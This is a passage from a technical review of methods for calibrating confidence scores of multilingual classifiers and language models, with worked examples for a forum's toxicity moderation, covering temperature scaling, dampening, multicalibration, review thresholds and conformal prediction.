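In English, calibration kept improving up to the last layer, but in nearly all the other languages it was best somewhat earlier, from about layer 24 in LLaMA3. The paper interprets this as a sign that the last layers specialize in producing English.

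The table shows results on multiple-choice questions in 15 languages. Isotonic regression fits a rising curve from confidence to accuracy, and here a single curve covers all the languages.

| Source of confidence | LLaMA3: ECE | LLaMA3: Brier | Aya: ECE | Aya: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 22.4% | 0.230 | 24.4% | 0.305 |
| Last layer, isotonic regression | 20.2% | 0.226 | 9.2% | 0.220 |
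| Same set of layers for all languages | 11.8% | 0.202 | 13.1% | 0.238 |
| LACE | 6.0% | 0.205 | 11.4% | 0.227 |
| LACE, temperature per language | 4.3% | 0.197 | 4.9% | 0.219 |

LACE looks much better by ECE than by Brier score. For LLaMA3, using one set of layers for all languages gave a slightly better Brier score than LACE, without needing a language identifier. For Aya, an ordinary curve on the last layer did almost as well as the full method. The paper fits LACE's temperatures separately for each language but fits only one last-layer temperature for all of them, so it doesn't show whether LACE beats fitting a plain temperature for each language.

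Some of the ECE figures can't be right under the usual definition, because ECE can never exceed the square root of the Brier score. For Mistral in Arabic, the paper gives a Brier score of 0.119, whose square root is 0.345, and an ECE of 41.2%. This may be because the calculation gave nearly empty bins the same weight as full ones. The Brier scores are therefore the safer evidence, and for LLaMA3 they support using the intermediate layers. AUROC also rose from 0.64 to 0.73, which temperature scaling could not achieve.

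The paper's averages by script have a different problem. It gives LLaMA3's last layer an ECE of 27.4% for non-Latin scripts and 16.3% for Latin ones. These averages match the figures for single languages only if Swahili and Yoruba, which use the Latin alphabet, count as non-Latin. With those two moved, the averages are 31.2% and 16.2% for LLaMA3, and 25.5% and 27.0% for Aya. So script predicts calibration error well in one model and not at all in the other. (The paper does not break down LACE's own results by script.)

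The direction of the error also differs between models. Aya was overconfident in every language. LLaMA3 was underconfident in most of them, with a mean confidence of 24% and an accuracy of 43% in Japanese, so dampening would have increased its error. This underconfidence may not carry over to classifiers. If four answer options shared all the probability, the top one would always have at least 25%, so LLaMA3 must have assigned some probability to other words, which a classifier with a fixed list of labels can't do.

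LACE used 1,000 labelled questions per language. With 500, it chose nearly the same layers (an overlap of 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1), but with 100 the overlap was only 0.51. Mislabelling the language of 20% of the questions raised LLaMA3's ECE only slightly, from 6.0% to 6.3%. Choosing the layers on a different task, a reading test, had a larger effect, giving an ECE of 15.6% on these questions.

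### A probe trained on English

A probe is a small classifier that takes a larger model's internal vectors as input. *Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) tests whether a probe trained in one language to recognize a model's wrong answers also works in languages it wasn't trained on. If so, a team could estimate reliability in Japanese using only labeled English examples.

The probe averages the vectors from all the layers, using weights learned in training. It multiplies each number in the average by another learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and turns the total into a probability that the answer is right. Kyriakou and colleagues tested it on short answers by two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, in six languages. They mainly report a probe trained on French, but also one trained on English. The table gives the English-trained probe's results on MKQA, a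 set of general-knowledge questions, with vectors taken from the end of the answer.

| Language | Llama: AUROC | Llama: ECE | Qwen3: AUROC | Qwen3: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.78 | 13% | 0.78 | 13% |
| French | 0.76 | 23% | 0.77 | 14% |
| Spanish | 0.74 | 20% | 0.79 | 25% |
| Polish | 0.72 | 41% | 0.74 | 21% |
| Russian | 0.74 | 52% | 0.70 | 25% |
| Japanese | 0.64 | 68% | 0.78 | 20% |

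When the language changed, the probe mostly kept its ability to separate right from wrong answers, but it often became less well calibrated. On a second set of questions, AUROC in the five other languages ranged from 0.71 to 0.80, and ECE from 11% to 27%.

Transfer was weakest in Japanese for Llama and in Russian for Qwen3. The French-trained probe also had an AUROC of only 0.64 on Qwen3's Japanese answers to MKQA. A much simpler score, the average probability of the words in the answer, reached 0.81 on the same answers, although its ECE was far worse. All six languages have ample training data, so the results provide little evidence about Tamil or Swahili.

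Kyriakou and colleagues suggest that calibration suffers when the model's accuracy differs between the two languages, because the probe has learned how often answers are right in English. Llama got 38% of the English questions right and 14% of the Japanese ones, but that 24-point difference can't fully explain an ECE of 68%. A probe trained on Japanese labels had an AUROC of 0.80 and an ECE of 10%, so the information was available but the English-trained probe decoded it incorrectly.

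Errors in the labels may also contribute. Another language model judged which answers were right, and it was least reliable in Japanese, where nearly all its mistakes came from rejecting right answers. If the true accuracy is 80% and a judge rejects 5% of the right answers, the measured accuracy is 76%, and the model looks 4 points more overconfident than it is. Human labellers who know one language better than another could make the same kind of error.

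Neither LACE nor this probe has been shown to work on an English-trained classifier like the forum's. The probe would be easy to adapt to a classifier built on a multilingual encoder, by training it on English comments to predict when the classifier is wrong. It is less promising for an English-only encoder, which is unlikely to represent English and Japanese in similar ways.

### Choosing a method

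The choice depends mostly on how many labels a team can get and whether it can see inside the model.

1. With only scores and no labels in a language, use thresholded confidence, disagreement with translations and the amount of pretraining data to decide which groups to label first. None of them is accurate enough to set a dampening factor.
2. Label 50 random comments in each large group. If accuracy is no better than guessing or always choosing the most common label, send the whole group to a person. *Beyond the Final Layer* advises against interpreting calibration figures at all when accuracy is at or below chance.
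3. In groups where the first 50 labels suggest a problem, collect 200 to 500 new ones, then report overconfidence with its interval. Groups too small for that have to borrow information from similar ones.
4. If the model's internal vectors are available but labels exist only in English, train a probe and use it to rank comments for review. Its probabilities need recalibrating on labels from the language itself.
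5. With internal vectors and about 500 labels in a language, try averaging the intermediate layers. Compare the result with a temperature fitted on the same labels, and keep the extra machinery only if it has a lower Brier score on comments that neither method has used.

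## Formulas for adjusting confidence by script and length

Suppose the forum has labelled 200 Thai comments and finds that its classifier is right on 70% of them, with a mean confidence of 0.90. Several formulas would lower the mean to 0.70, but they change individual scores very differently. For example, one common formula makes the classifier more confident whenever it labels a comment "harmless".

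### Four corrections on the same scores

The table applies four formulas to the probability that a comment is toxic. The first multiplies the probability by 0.7. The second applies linear dampening with a factor of 0.5 and a neutral point of 0.5. The third applies a temperature of 2. The fourth applies the same temperature and then adds a bias of −0.5 to the logit for toxic.

| Original score | Times 0.7 | Linear, λ = 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 2, bias −0.5 |
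|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

The common mistake is to multiply a Thai comment's toxic score by 0.7 to add caution. This makes the classifier more confident that the comment is harmless. A toxic score of 0.20 means the classifier is 80% confident that the comment is harmless, and multiplying the score by 0.7 raises that confidence to 86%. The forum approves comments with a toxic score of 0.10 or less, so after the multiplication it also approves Thai comments with original scores between 0.10 and 0.14 without review.

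Multiplying both labels' probabilities by 0.7 makes them sum to 0.7, and rescaling them to sum to one restores the original scores. Adding half of the missing 0.3 to each label instead changes the score of 0.20 to 0.14 + 0.15 = 0.29, which is linear dampening with a λ of 0.7. Multiplication alone is linear dampening towards zero, so a comment the classifier can't interpret at all gets a score of zero, meaning certainly harmless.

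Linear dampening and temperature scaling give similar results near 0.5 and differ most near 0 and 1. The bias moves every score in the same direction, so it can change a label, as it does for the score of 0.60.

### Fitting the dampening factor

With two labels and a neutral point of 0.5, the λ that makes mean confidence equal accuracy is

λ = (accuracy − π)/(mean confidence − π) = (0.70 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50) = 0.5

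This works because the linear formula moves the mean the same way it moves each score. A confidence of 0.96 then becomes 0.73, and even a confidence of 1 becomes only 0.75. λ has to be at least 0.8 for any score to reach the forum's threshold of 0.9.

The estimate of λ is also imprecise. With 200 labels, its 95% interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.66. With 50 labels, it runs from 0.18 to 0.82, so the forum couldn't rule out that some Thai comments should score above the threshold.

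Whether the cap of 0.75 is appropriate depends on why the classifier is overconfident. Suppose it gives calibrated scores to half of the Thai comments and gives the other half scores unrelated to their content. If both halves have the same spread of scores, an answer with confidence p is right with probability 0.5p + 0.5 × 0.5, which is exactly linear dampening with a λ of 0.5. The cap is correct in this case because half of even the highest scores are unrelated to the comments' content.

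Dividing the logits by a temperature is the right correction when a classifier counts the same evidence more than once. For example, if a naive Bayes filter receives every word twice and both labels are equally common, its logits are twice as large as they should be, and a temperature of 2 corrects them. A very high score still indicates strong evidence in this case. A temperature of 2 lowers a score of 0.96 to 0.83, but adjusted scores can still approach 1.

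A temperature of 2 would be too low for the Thai comments, since it lowers a confidence of 0.90 only to 0.75. If all the scores were close to 0.90, the right temperature would be 2.6. At a raw confidence of 0.998, that temperature predicts that 92% of answers are right, while linear dampening predicts 75%. About 50 labelled answers near that score should be enough to choose between the two formulas.

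### Fitting a temperature

The usual way to fit T is to minimize log loss, the average of −log(probability given to the correct label) over a labelled sample. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) tries every value of log T from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.025, which covers temperatures from about 0.05 to 20.

A simple search is enough to find T because, as Mattei and Loureiro prove, the log loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of 1/T and has a single minimum if the sample contains at least one wrong answer. At that minimum, the actual log loss equals the log loss expected if the corrected probabilities were right.

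If every answer in the sample is right, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the fitted classifier becomes completely certain of everything. This could easily happen with 50 one-word comments like "ok". Mattei and Loureiro mention two remedies. The first forbids temperatures below 1, so the correction can never raise confidence. The second is a form of smoothing that keeps the fitted temperature from becoming extreme. Smoothing is preferable where the classifier may be underconfident on a group, since forbidding temperatures below 1 would leave that uncorrected.

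One can also choose T so that mean confidence equals accuracy, as with λ above. This is less sensitive to a few very confident errors. A wrong answer at 0.999 adds 6.9 to the total log loss, three times as much as one at 0.90, but the two add almost the same amount to mean confidence.

Services that round their probabilities can return 0.00, which has no logarithm. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* replaces zeros with 0.005. Other replacements between 0.001 and 0.01 left the ECE of the commercial model Jev between 3.8% and 5.1% after correction, so the choice made little difference on average. But it can change individual decisions. With two labels and a temperature of 2.6, a score of 1.00 becomes 0.89 if the zero is replaced with 0.005, which is below the forum's threshold, and 0.93 if it is replaced with 0.001, which is above it.

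When the new source has no labels, one can use a temperature fitted on other data. The same paper fitted temperatures for two emotion classifiers on test data similar to their training data, then applied them to different data. The resulting ECEs were 12.0% and 10.1%, so such a temperature does not replace a few labels from the new source.

### Choosing the neutral point

An ordinary temperature pulls the scores for both labels towards 0.5, which can distort the predicted share of a rare label. Mattei and Loureiro warn that temperature can change class proportions in unexpected ways. Suppose 92% of a forum's comments have a toxic score of 0.01 and 8% have a score of 0.90. The mean is 0.08, in line with the forum's actual rate of toxic comments. A temperature of 2 changes the scores to 0.09 and 0.75, which raises the mean to 0.14.

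To pull scores towards another neutral point, one can measure the logit from that point:

new logit = logit(π) + (logit(p) − logit(π))/T

Here logit(p) means ln(p/(1 − p)). The formula is equivalent to temperature scaling with a bias of (1 − 1/T) × logit(π), so a bias can set the neutral point, π. The table uses π = 0.08.

| Original score | Times 0.7 | Linear, λ = 0.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
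| 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Lowering 0.20 to 0.14 is correct here because 0.20 is above the base rate. A score of 0.04 is below the base rate, so dampening raises it toward the base rate, while multiplication wrongly lowers it.

Matching the means can't determine λ here. If π is the true share of toxic comments, the mean of the dampened scores equals π only when λ is 0 or the original mean was already π. One can instead choose the λ with the lowest Brier score, which has a simple formula:

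λ = Σ(p − π)(y − π)/Σ(p − π)²

where y is 1 for a toxic comment and 0 for a harmless one. Take four comments, one of them toxic, so π is 0.25. The toxic one and a harmless one score 0.9, and the other two score 0.1. The top of the fraction is 0.40 and the bottom is 0.89, so λ is 0.45. The scores become 0.54 and 0.18.

A neutral point of 1/K makes sense when no label is much more common than the others. Šuppa and Kopčan make a similar choice when they score decision models. They compare each model with uniform guessing on multiple-choice questions, and with a constant prediction of the base rate on yes/no and rating tasks where some answers are much more common. On the toxicity benchmark RTP-LX, seven of the eleven models had a worse Brier score than the base rate, so replacing all their predictions with the base rate would have improved their Brier scores.

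That base rate has to be local. Annotators for each of RTP-LX's 38 language versions labelled the same items separately, and their toxicity ratings differed from the English ones in 54% of comparisons. An English base rate could therefore be a poor neutral point for Thai, even if the comments had the same content.

### Estimating a bias for each label

In *Unleashing the Multilingual Encoder Potential*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2023) study a case where the bias is very large. They had encoders with no task training fill in a blank, as in "All in all, it was ___", and compared the probabilities of "good" and "bad". With no review before the blank, BERT gave "good" a probability of 0.92.

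If a classifier gives "good" a probability of 0.92 when there is no review, then a probability of 0.90 for an actual review is slight evidence that the review is negative. Dividing the review's positive and negative probabilities (0.90 and 0.10) by the no-review probabilities (0.92 and 0.08), then rescaling the results to sum to 1, lowers the probability of "good" to 0.44, so the label changes to negative.

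They also tested dividing each label's probability by its average over all the unlabelled test texts. Across 25 languages, this raised mBERT's accuracy at classifying news topics from 32.8% to 53.8%, and XLM-R's from 45.4% to 63.3%. Corrections helped less in languages missing from the encoder's pretraining data. An English-trained classifier would probably gain much less, because training on labelled examples removes most of this kind of bias, at least in English.

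The method also suits tasks in which the labels are about equally common. But on the forum, where the average toxic score is about 0.08, it would label a comment toxic at a score of 0.10. Multiplying the results by the known label shares before rescaling them would avoid this.

With two labels, a bias adds only one number to fit, but the count grows quickly as labels are added. For an assistant with 60 intents, temperature scaling fits one number, and adding a bias for each intent brings the total to about 60. Matrix scaling, which lets every logit affect every other, fits 3,660. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) suggests vector scaling as a compromise, with one multiplier and one bias per label. It warns that separate temperatures for each class or score range need more data and may overfit. However, Jiang and colleagues found that Gaussian process calibration, a more flexible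 method, did better than temperature scaling on complex tasks such as extracting events.

Rare labels make even one bias hard to estimate. If 8% of the 200 Thai comments are toxic, the sample has only 16 toxic comments. That small count alone gives the log-odds of the toxic rate a 95% interval of about ±0.5, as large as the bias in the first table. Fitting one bias to several languages together is usually safer.

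### One correction for language and length

Ten languages with four length bands each would need 40 separate temperatures. A joint correction needs far fewer numbers, because it adds one term for the language and one for the length:

log T = a + u(language) + s(length)

The logarithm keeps T positive and means that the two effects multiply. Suppose English comments of ordinary length need no correction, u is 0.4 for Thai, and s is 0.3 for very short comments. A confidence of 0.97 then changes as follows:

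| | Ordinary length | Very short |
|---|---|---|
| English | T = 1.00, confidence 0.97 | T = 1.35, confidence 0.93 |
| Thai | T = 1.49, confidence 0.91 | T = 2.01, confidence 0.85 |

Only the very short Thai comment falls below 0.9. Neither condition alone would have been enough.

The shape of s depends on how the classifier combines its evidence. For a classifier that averages, the noise in the average has a variance proportional to 1/n, as in Janga and Zhan's analysis of detectors. Suppose that real differences between texts with the same label add a constant variance A, and that the noise adds B/n. If the scores are roughly normal, the correct logit is inversely proportional to the total variance. A classifier tuned on long texts ignores B/n, so its logits are too large by a factor of

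T = (A + B/n)/A = 1 + c/n, where c = B/A

If c is 5 words, T is 6 for one word, 2 for five words and 1.1 for 50.

For a classifier that adds up correlated evidence, T should instead rise with length. If every pair of words has correlation r, the same reasoning gives T = 1 + r(n − 1). In the earlier naive Bayes example, 100 words were worth ten independent ones, so T is 10 at 100 words and r is about 0.09. At three words, T is about 1.2.

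An encoder may follow neither formula, so fitting a flexible curve is safer. One option is to adjust the character counts for languages such as Chinese, then fit a piecewise linear function of log length whose segments meet at 5, 20 and 100 characters.

Kelly and Smyth tried a continuous length term on the Yelp reviews, but it did no better than ignoring length. Separate length bands had helped slightly. The term was linear in length, although errors were more common in both very short and very long reviews. It also shifted all scores at a given length by the same amount on the log-odds scale, whereas a temperature would have pulled high and low scores closer together.

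A continuous term can work when its shape fits the data. With a squared term for age, the same approach lowered the calibration error measured by age to 1.87% on the income data, slightly better than the 2.11% for separate age bands. On a bank marketing dataset, the squared term did worse, with an error of 1.13% compared with 0.52% for the bands.

The joint formula assumes that shortness has the same effect in every language. That is clearly wrong for a word-count classifier that discards all Japanese text, since a long Japanese comment gives it no more evidence than a short one. An interaction term can give Japanese its own length curve, but estimating it takes a lot of data. With 50 labels in each of four cells (short and long, English and Japanese) and 80% accuracy, the standard error of the interaction is 11 points, so an effect smaller than about 22 points would be hard to distinguish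 from noise. The forum should therefore keep an interaction only if it lowers the log loss on labelled comments not used in the fit.

### Groups with few labels

The estimate for a group with few labels can also use data from the other groups. The usual method is a weighted average of the group's own estimate and the pooled estimate. The group's own estimate gets a weight of m/(m + k), where m is the number of labels in the group and k is a constant.

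Suppose the log T estimated from 40 labels for very short Thai comments is 0.9, while the pooled estimate is 0.4. With a k of 100, the group's own estimate has a weight of 40/140, or 0.29. The combined log T is 0.29 × 0.9 + 0.71 × 0.4 = 0.54, which is a temperature of 1.7. The group's own estimate would give a temperature of 2.5, and the pooled estimate would give 1.5. With 400 labels and the same estimates, the weight would be 0.8 and the temperature 2.2.

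The best k is the noise variance of a single label divided by the variance of the true differences between groups. At 80% accuracy, the noise in one label has a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points. If true overconfidence varies between groups with a standard deviation of 4 points, then k = (40/4)² = 100.

The true spread between groups also has to be estimated. Suppose the overconfidence estimates for ten groups of 200 labels each have a standard deviation of 5 points, or a variance of 25. Noise accounts for about 8 of that variance, which leaves 17, so k is 1,600/17, or about 94.

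The best k can be much larger. The gaps that Du and colleagues report for 13 languages have a standard deviation of only 0.9 points, which would put k at about 1,900. Forty Thai labels would then have a weight of 2%. But those gaps are averages over 25 models and many tasks, and languages differ more for a single model on a toxicity task, so a forum should estimate k from its own groups.

For short Thai comments, the best pooled estimate is the joint formula's prediction, which already accounts for patterns in other Thai comments and other short comments. Shrinkage then applies only to the remaining difference. This lets the formula include part of each interaction instead of keeping or dropping it entirely.

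Shrinkage does harm when a group really does differ from the others. mBERT's accuracy on Thai sentence pairs was about 45 points below its confidence, and a weight of 0.29 would have removed most of the correction it needed. But a gap that large is easy to detect, since with 40 labels it is about six standard errors. The forum should look for such groups before shrinking and send them to a person.

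### The procedure in pseudocode

```
FIT, using labelled comments outside the classifier's training data
  z = log of each label's probability, with zeros replaced by 0.005
  find a, u, s and the label biases b that minimise
      average log loss of softmax(z / T + b)
      + a penalty on large u and on sharp bends in s
      where log T = a + u[language] + s(length)
  for each group (language and length band) with m labels:
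      r = extra log T, between -1 and 1, that minimises the group's log loss
      d[group] = r * m / (m + k)
  u[unknown] = mean of the fitted u + one standard deviation

SCORE a new comment
  if none of its text survives tokenization:
      return the neutral point
  for each language from the identifier, with probability P:
      L = the language if it has labels, otherwise "unknown"
      T = exp(a + u[L] + s(length) + d[L, band])    # d = 0 without labels
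      q = softmax(z / T + b)
  return the average of all q, weighted by P
```

The penalty on u shrinks its value for languages with few labels, much as the factor m/(m + k) does. The limits on r keep the fit from diverging in groups with no wrong answers.

A language without labels gets the average of the fitted values of u plus one standard deviation, so its temperature is higher than the average language's. The forum will probably have labelled its most common languages first, and classifiers tend to do better on those, so the average alone would be too low. If the fitted values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, the unlabelled language gets 0.48, which is a temperature of 1.6 at ordinary length if a is zero. Adding one standard deviation is a judgement, and a forum that can't review many comments might add less.

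### A temperature for every input

The joint formula gives each comment a temperature based on its script and length. Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022) go further in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* and predict a temperature from the classifier's internal features. They object that a single temperature above 1 lowers the confidence of right and wrong answers alike.

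The method learns where each class's examples usually lie in feature space. For a new input, it calculates how typical the input is of each class, and a small network turns those values into a temperature. Misclassified inputs tended to lie far from the centre of their class, so the network can give inputs far from the centre a higher temperature. As with a single temperature for all inputs, this never changes the predicted label.

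Joy and colleagues explain that this network must learn from data the classifier was not trained on, because the classifier gets nearly all its training examples right and a temperature learned from them would only fall. The joint formula needs separate data for the same reason. Joy and colleagues report better calibration on three image datasets, including under changes in the data, but did not test text or a change of language. A network also needs more labels than the joint formula does, which is a problem for a forum with only 200 Thai labels.

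### Multicalibration

A 12-character Thai comment falls into three overlapping groups: Thai comments, short comments and short Thai comments. Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated in every such group, at every level of confidence.

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) measures a group's error as the average squared distance between confidence and accuracy. If half of the Thai answers have a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.7, and the other half are calibrated, the error is 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. The scores are α-multicalibrated if each group's error is at most α divided by the group's share of all inputs.

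This limit is loose for rare languages. With an α of 0.001, a language with 10% of the traffic has a limit of 0.01, so the Thai scores would fail. A language with 1% of the traffic has a limit of 0.1, so its scores could be wrong by 31 points at every level and still pass.

A simple algorithm finds the group and confidence level where a correction would reduce the Brier score the most, replaces the confidence there with the observed accuracy, and repeats until every group passes. If Thai answers with 0.9 confidence make up 5% of all answers and 70% of them are correct, changing their confidence to 0.7 lowers the Brier score by 0.05 × 0.2², or 0.002. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) adapts this kind of search to incomplete labels, which could suit a forum with some confirmed toxic comments and many unlabelled ones.

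Extra groups can reveal errors that cancel out in larger ones. Fedorova and her co-authors give an example from a predictor of whether a language model's answers are right. On computer security questions, answers with a confidence of 70–80% looked calibrated, with a mean confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, and 90.6% otherwise.

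On four question sets, adding groups based on the reasoning lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with topics alone. An extra group can provably help only if it carries information about errors that the existing groups lack. For the forum, grouping comments by the share of their text that becomes unknown tokens might add such information, while a second script label for Thai would add none.

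*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest practical test, which comes from Meta. Its method needs only a list of features, such as language and length, and finds the miscalibrated groups itself. It fits decision trees to the remaining errors, with the current score as one of the inputs, and repeats this until the loss on held-out data stops improving. In live tests on 27 models, it did significantly better than Platt scaling (a fitted slope and bias) on 24.

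On another platform, Tax and colleagues compared 120 production models with and without the method. ECE improved for 86% of them, and the median change was a 54% reduction. But ECE rose by at least 8% for the worst tenth, and by at least 26% for the worst tenth in a second round with 65 models. They attribute most of the bad cases they examined to engineers' mistakes in setting up the training and test data. They also warn that the method can do harm if the data change after fitting, and they have not tested it on text.

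The method would also need too many labelled comments for a small forum. To prevent overfitting, it creates a group only if the sum of p(1 − p) over its examples is at least 20. At a score of 0.97, each comment contributes 0.029, so a group needs about 690 labelled comments. With 200 Thai labels, the trees could not separate Thai comments with confident scores from the rest, so the joint formula with shrinkage would be the better choice.

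### Why these corrections cannot improve the ranking within a group

Applying a strictly increasing correction f to a group's confidences can't change the group's AUROC, which is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer where the right answer has the higher confidence. For any such pair with confidences c₁ and c₂, f(c₁) is greater than f(c₂) exactly when c₁ is greater than c₂, so every pair keeps its order.

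With two labels, this covers any temperature and any linear dampening towards 0.5 with λ above zero. Corrections with flat stretches, such as isotonic regression, can turn some pairs into ties. Each tie counts as half, so these corrections can move the AUROC up or down.

With three or more labels, a temperature can change which of two answers has the higher confidence, because the adjusted confidence also depends on the other labels' probabilities. Suppose one answer has probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and another has 0.55, 0.45 and 0. At a temperature of 2, the first confidence falls to 0.46 and the second only to 0.53. A bias can also reorder answers with different labels, because it raises the confidence of one label and lowers that of the other. But it doesn't separate toxic from harmless comments any better, because it leaves the order of their toxic scores unchanged.

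Corrections that differ between groups can improve the ranking over all comments. Suppose two correct English answers have confidences of 0.80 and 0.70 and a wrong one has 0.60, while a correct Thai answer has 0.95 and two wrong ones have 0.90 and 0.85. The AUROC is 1 within each language, but only 0.56 over both together, because only five of the nine pairs of a correct and a wrong answer are in the right order. A λ of 0.4 changes the Thai confidences to 0.68, 0.66 and 0.64, which puts all nine pairs in the right order without changing the order within Thai.

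This gain may be small in practice. AUROC, which here measures how well a model separates the two labels, improved for 80% of the 120 models at Meta, but the median gain was only 0.17%, even though the trees can reorder scores within a group.

The same argument casts doubt on a gain reported in *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier. With a threshold fitted for each category of harmful content, the classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.603. Fitting a temperature for each category as well, on 172 examples, raised it to 0.699. But a temperature followed by a threshold makes the same decisions as some other threshold on the original score, so the temperature can't have improved the classifier's ability to tell harmful text from harmless. One possible explanation for the gain is that the search tried only widely spaced thresholds and missed the best ones when most scores were close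 to 0 or 1.

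## Thresholds, abstention and human review

The forum acts on a comment only if its score reaches 0.9, so a correction matters only when it moves a score across that threshold. If the forum uses scores for nothing else, choosing a dampening factor is an indirect way of choosing a threshold. It is also risky, because some factors that look reasonable end automatic handling for a whole language and others let everything through.

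### Dampening as a change of threshold

Linear dampening replaces a score p with π + λ(p − π), and the system acts if the result is at least τ, the threshold. Solving for p gives the raw score that a comment needs:

p ≥ π + (τ − π)/λ

With a neutral point π of 0.5 and a threshold τ of 0.8, a λ of 0.8 raises the threshold on the raw score to 0.875, and a λ of 0.5 raises it to 1.1. A probability cannot exceed 1, so in the second case the classifier never acts on any comment in that group. This happens whenever λ is below (τ − π)/(1 − π), which is 0.6 in this example.

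Temperature scaling has no such cut-off. With two labels and a threshold of 0.8, the original score must reach 0.94 at a temperature of 2 and 0.996 at a temperature of 4. But if a service rounds its probabilities to two decimals, only a score of 1.00 can meet the 0.996 requirement.

A group that never clears the threshold is easy to miss, because it produces no automatic errors and the overall error rate falls. The only visible sign is a longer review queue, which a busy week could also explain. Before release, the team should calculate the raw threshold for every group and reject any above 1. It should also run the new settings on last month's comments, since a raw threshold of 0.98 still sends every Thai comment to review if the classifier never scores one above 0.97. After release, a dashboard should show coverage for each group and leave the error rate blank when there were no automatic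 decisions.

A neutral point above the threshold causes the opposite failure. If 92% of comments are harmless, the neutral point for "harmless" is 0.92, which is above the forum's threshold of 0.9. A λ of 0.5 then lowers the raw threshold for approval from 0.90 to 0.88. With a λ of 0, every comment scores 0.92 and the forum approves them all. The pseudocode in the previous section returns the neutral point when none of a comment's text survives tokenization, so with this neutral point the forum needs a separate rule to send such comments to a moderator.

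Dampening also has an all-or-nothing effect if nearly all scores are 0 or 1. Any λ moves all the scores of 1 to the same value, so either all of them clear the threshold or none do. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports such scores in a guard model, a classifier that screens messages to and from a language model. The guard wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. A guard that returned only a label had an ECE of 4.3%, which a single temperature lowered to 1.5%.

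If the scores are only compared with a threshold, fitting the threshold on labelled comments is simpler than dampening the probabilities. Dampening is still necessary if other software compares scores between languages, for example to sort a single review queue, or weighs them against the consequences of errors.

### Carrying a threshold to another language

A threshold fitted on English often lets through more errors in other languages. In Tamil, for example, the share of wrong answers among those accepted doubled. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) fitted thresholds on 1,000 American English requests to keep 95% of accepted answers right, then applied them to MASSIVE's 51 other locales. Calibration error stayed low, but the 95% target did not carry over. The paper's explanation is that accuracy among the accepted English answers was only about one percentage point above the target, which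 left little room for it to fall in another language.

A stricter English threshold would allow for a larger drop in accuracy in other languages. If 98% of accepted English answers were right, accuracy among accepted answers could be three points lower in another language and still meet a 95% target. But the forum would then send more English comments to moderators, and it would not know how large a drop to allow for in each language.

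Research on speech shows that a threshold set in one language can work in others. *Towards Multilingual End-of-Turn Detection using Frozen Speech Encoders* (2026) set a threshold in one language for detecting when a speaker has finished, then reused it unchanged in others. The target false-alarm rate was 5%, and the actual rate was between 3.5% and 6.5% in all 20 language pairs. In *Language Orthogonalization of Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Cross-lingual Parkinson's Detection* (2026), thresholds set on ordinary speech features caught fewer Parkinson's patients in a new language than intended. They came close to the intended rate after a step designed to remove language information from the features. Transfer therefore depends partly on the features a classifier uses, but neither result shows how an English-trained text classifier would behave.

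A team that wants one threshold for many languages can also spread its labels across those languages. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a language model would solve a problem. Ranking carried over from English better than calibration did, as Kyriakou and colleagues also found for their probes. Spreading the same number of labels over several languages lowered the mean Brier score from 0.171 to 0.154 and the ECE for all eight models.

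In *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning*, Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues (2026) compared nine ways of estimating uncertainty to study when language models should abstain from multiple-choice questions in 22 languages. Telling a model to reason in English, while leaving the question in its original language, made the estimates much better in languages with little training data and closed the gap with well-resourced ones. They conclude that the models mostly understood the questions but had trouble generating text in those languages.

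This should make a shared threshold more practical, but it doesn't guarantee equal error rates, because the threshold that gives a 5% error rate also depends on the model's accuracy in each language. The method doesn't apply to an encoder that returns a probability in one step, since there is no written reasoning to switch into English. Alfarano and colleagues found that token probabilities worked best for smaller models and the model's stated certainty worked best for larger ones. A team that moves to a larger model may therefore have to change both the score it uses and the threshold.

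### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction fits a threshold with a guarantee that holds even for a badly calibrated classifier. It returns a set of labels, and the system acts only if the set contains exactly one. The split version works as follows:

1. Take n labelled comments that the classifier did not train on. For each, calculate s, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.
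2. Choose α, the share of sets that may miss the correct label. Sort the values of s from smallest to largest, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
3. For a new comment, put every label with a probability of at least 1 − q in the set.

Say the forum has 99 labelled Thai comments and sets α to 0.1. The position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, and the 90th smallest s is, say, 0.80. A label then needs a probability of at least 0.20. A comment with a toxic score of 0.97 gets the set {toxic}, and the forum deletes it. A comment with a toxic score of 0.75 gets both labels, because "harmless" has 0.25, and goes to a moderator. (If q were 0.30, a label would need 0.70, and a comment scored 0.60 and 0.40 would get an empty set. That comment would go to a moderator too.)

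The guarantee, like the one for Janga and Zhan's detectors, comes from counting ranks. If the new comment comes from the same source as the other 99, its s has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90 of the 100, and in that case the set contains the correct label. Set coverage is the share of sets that contain the correct label.

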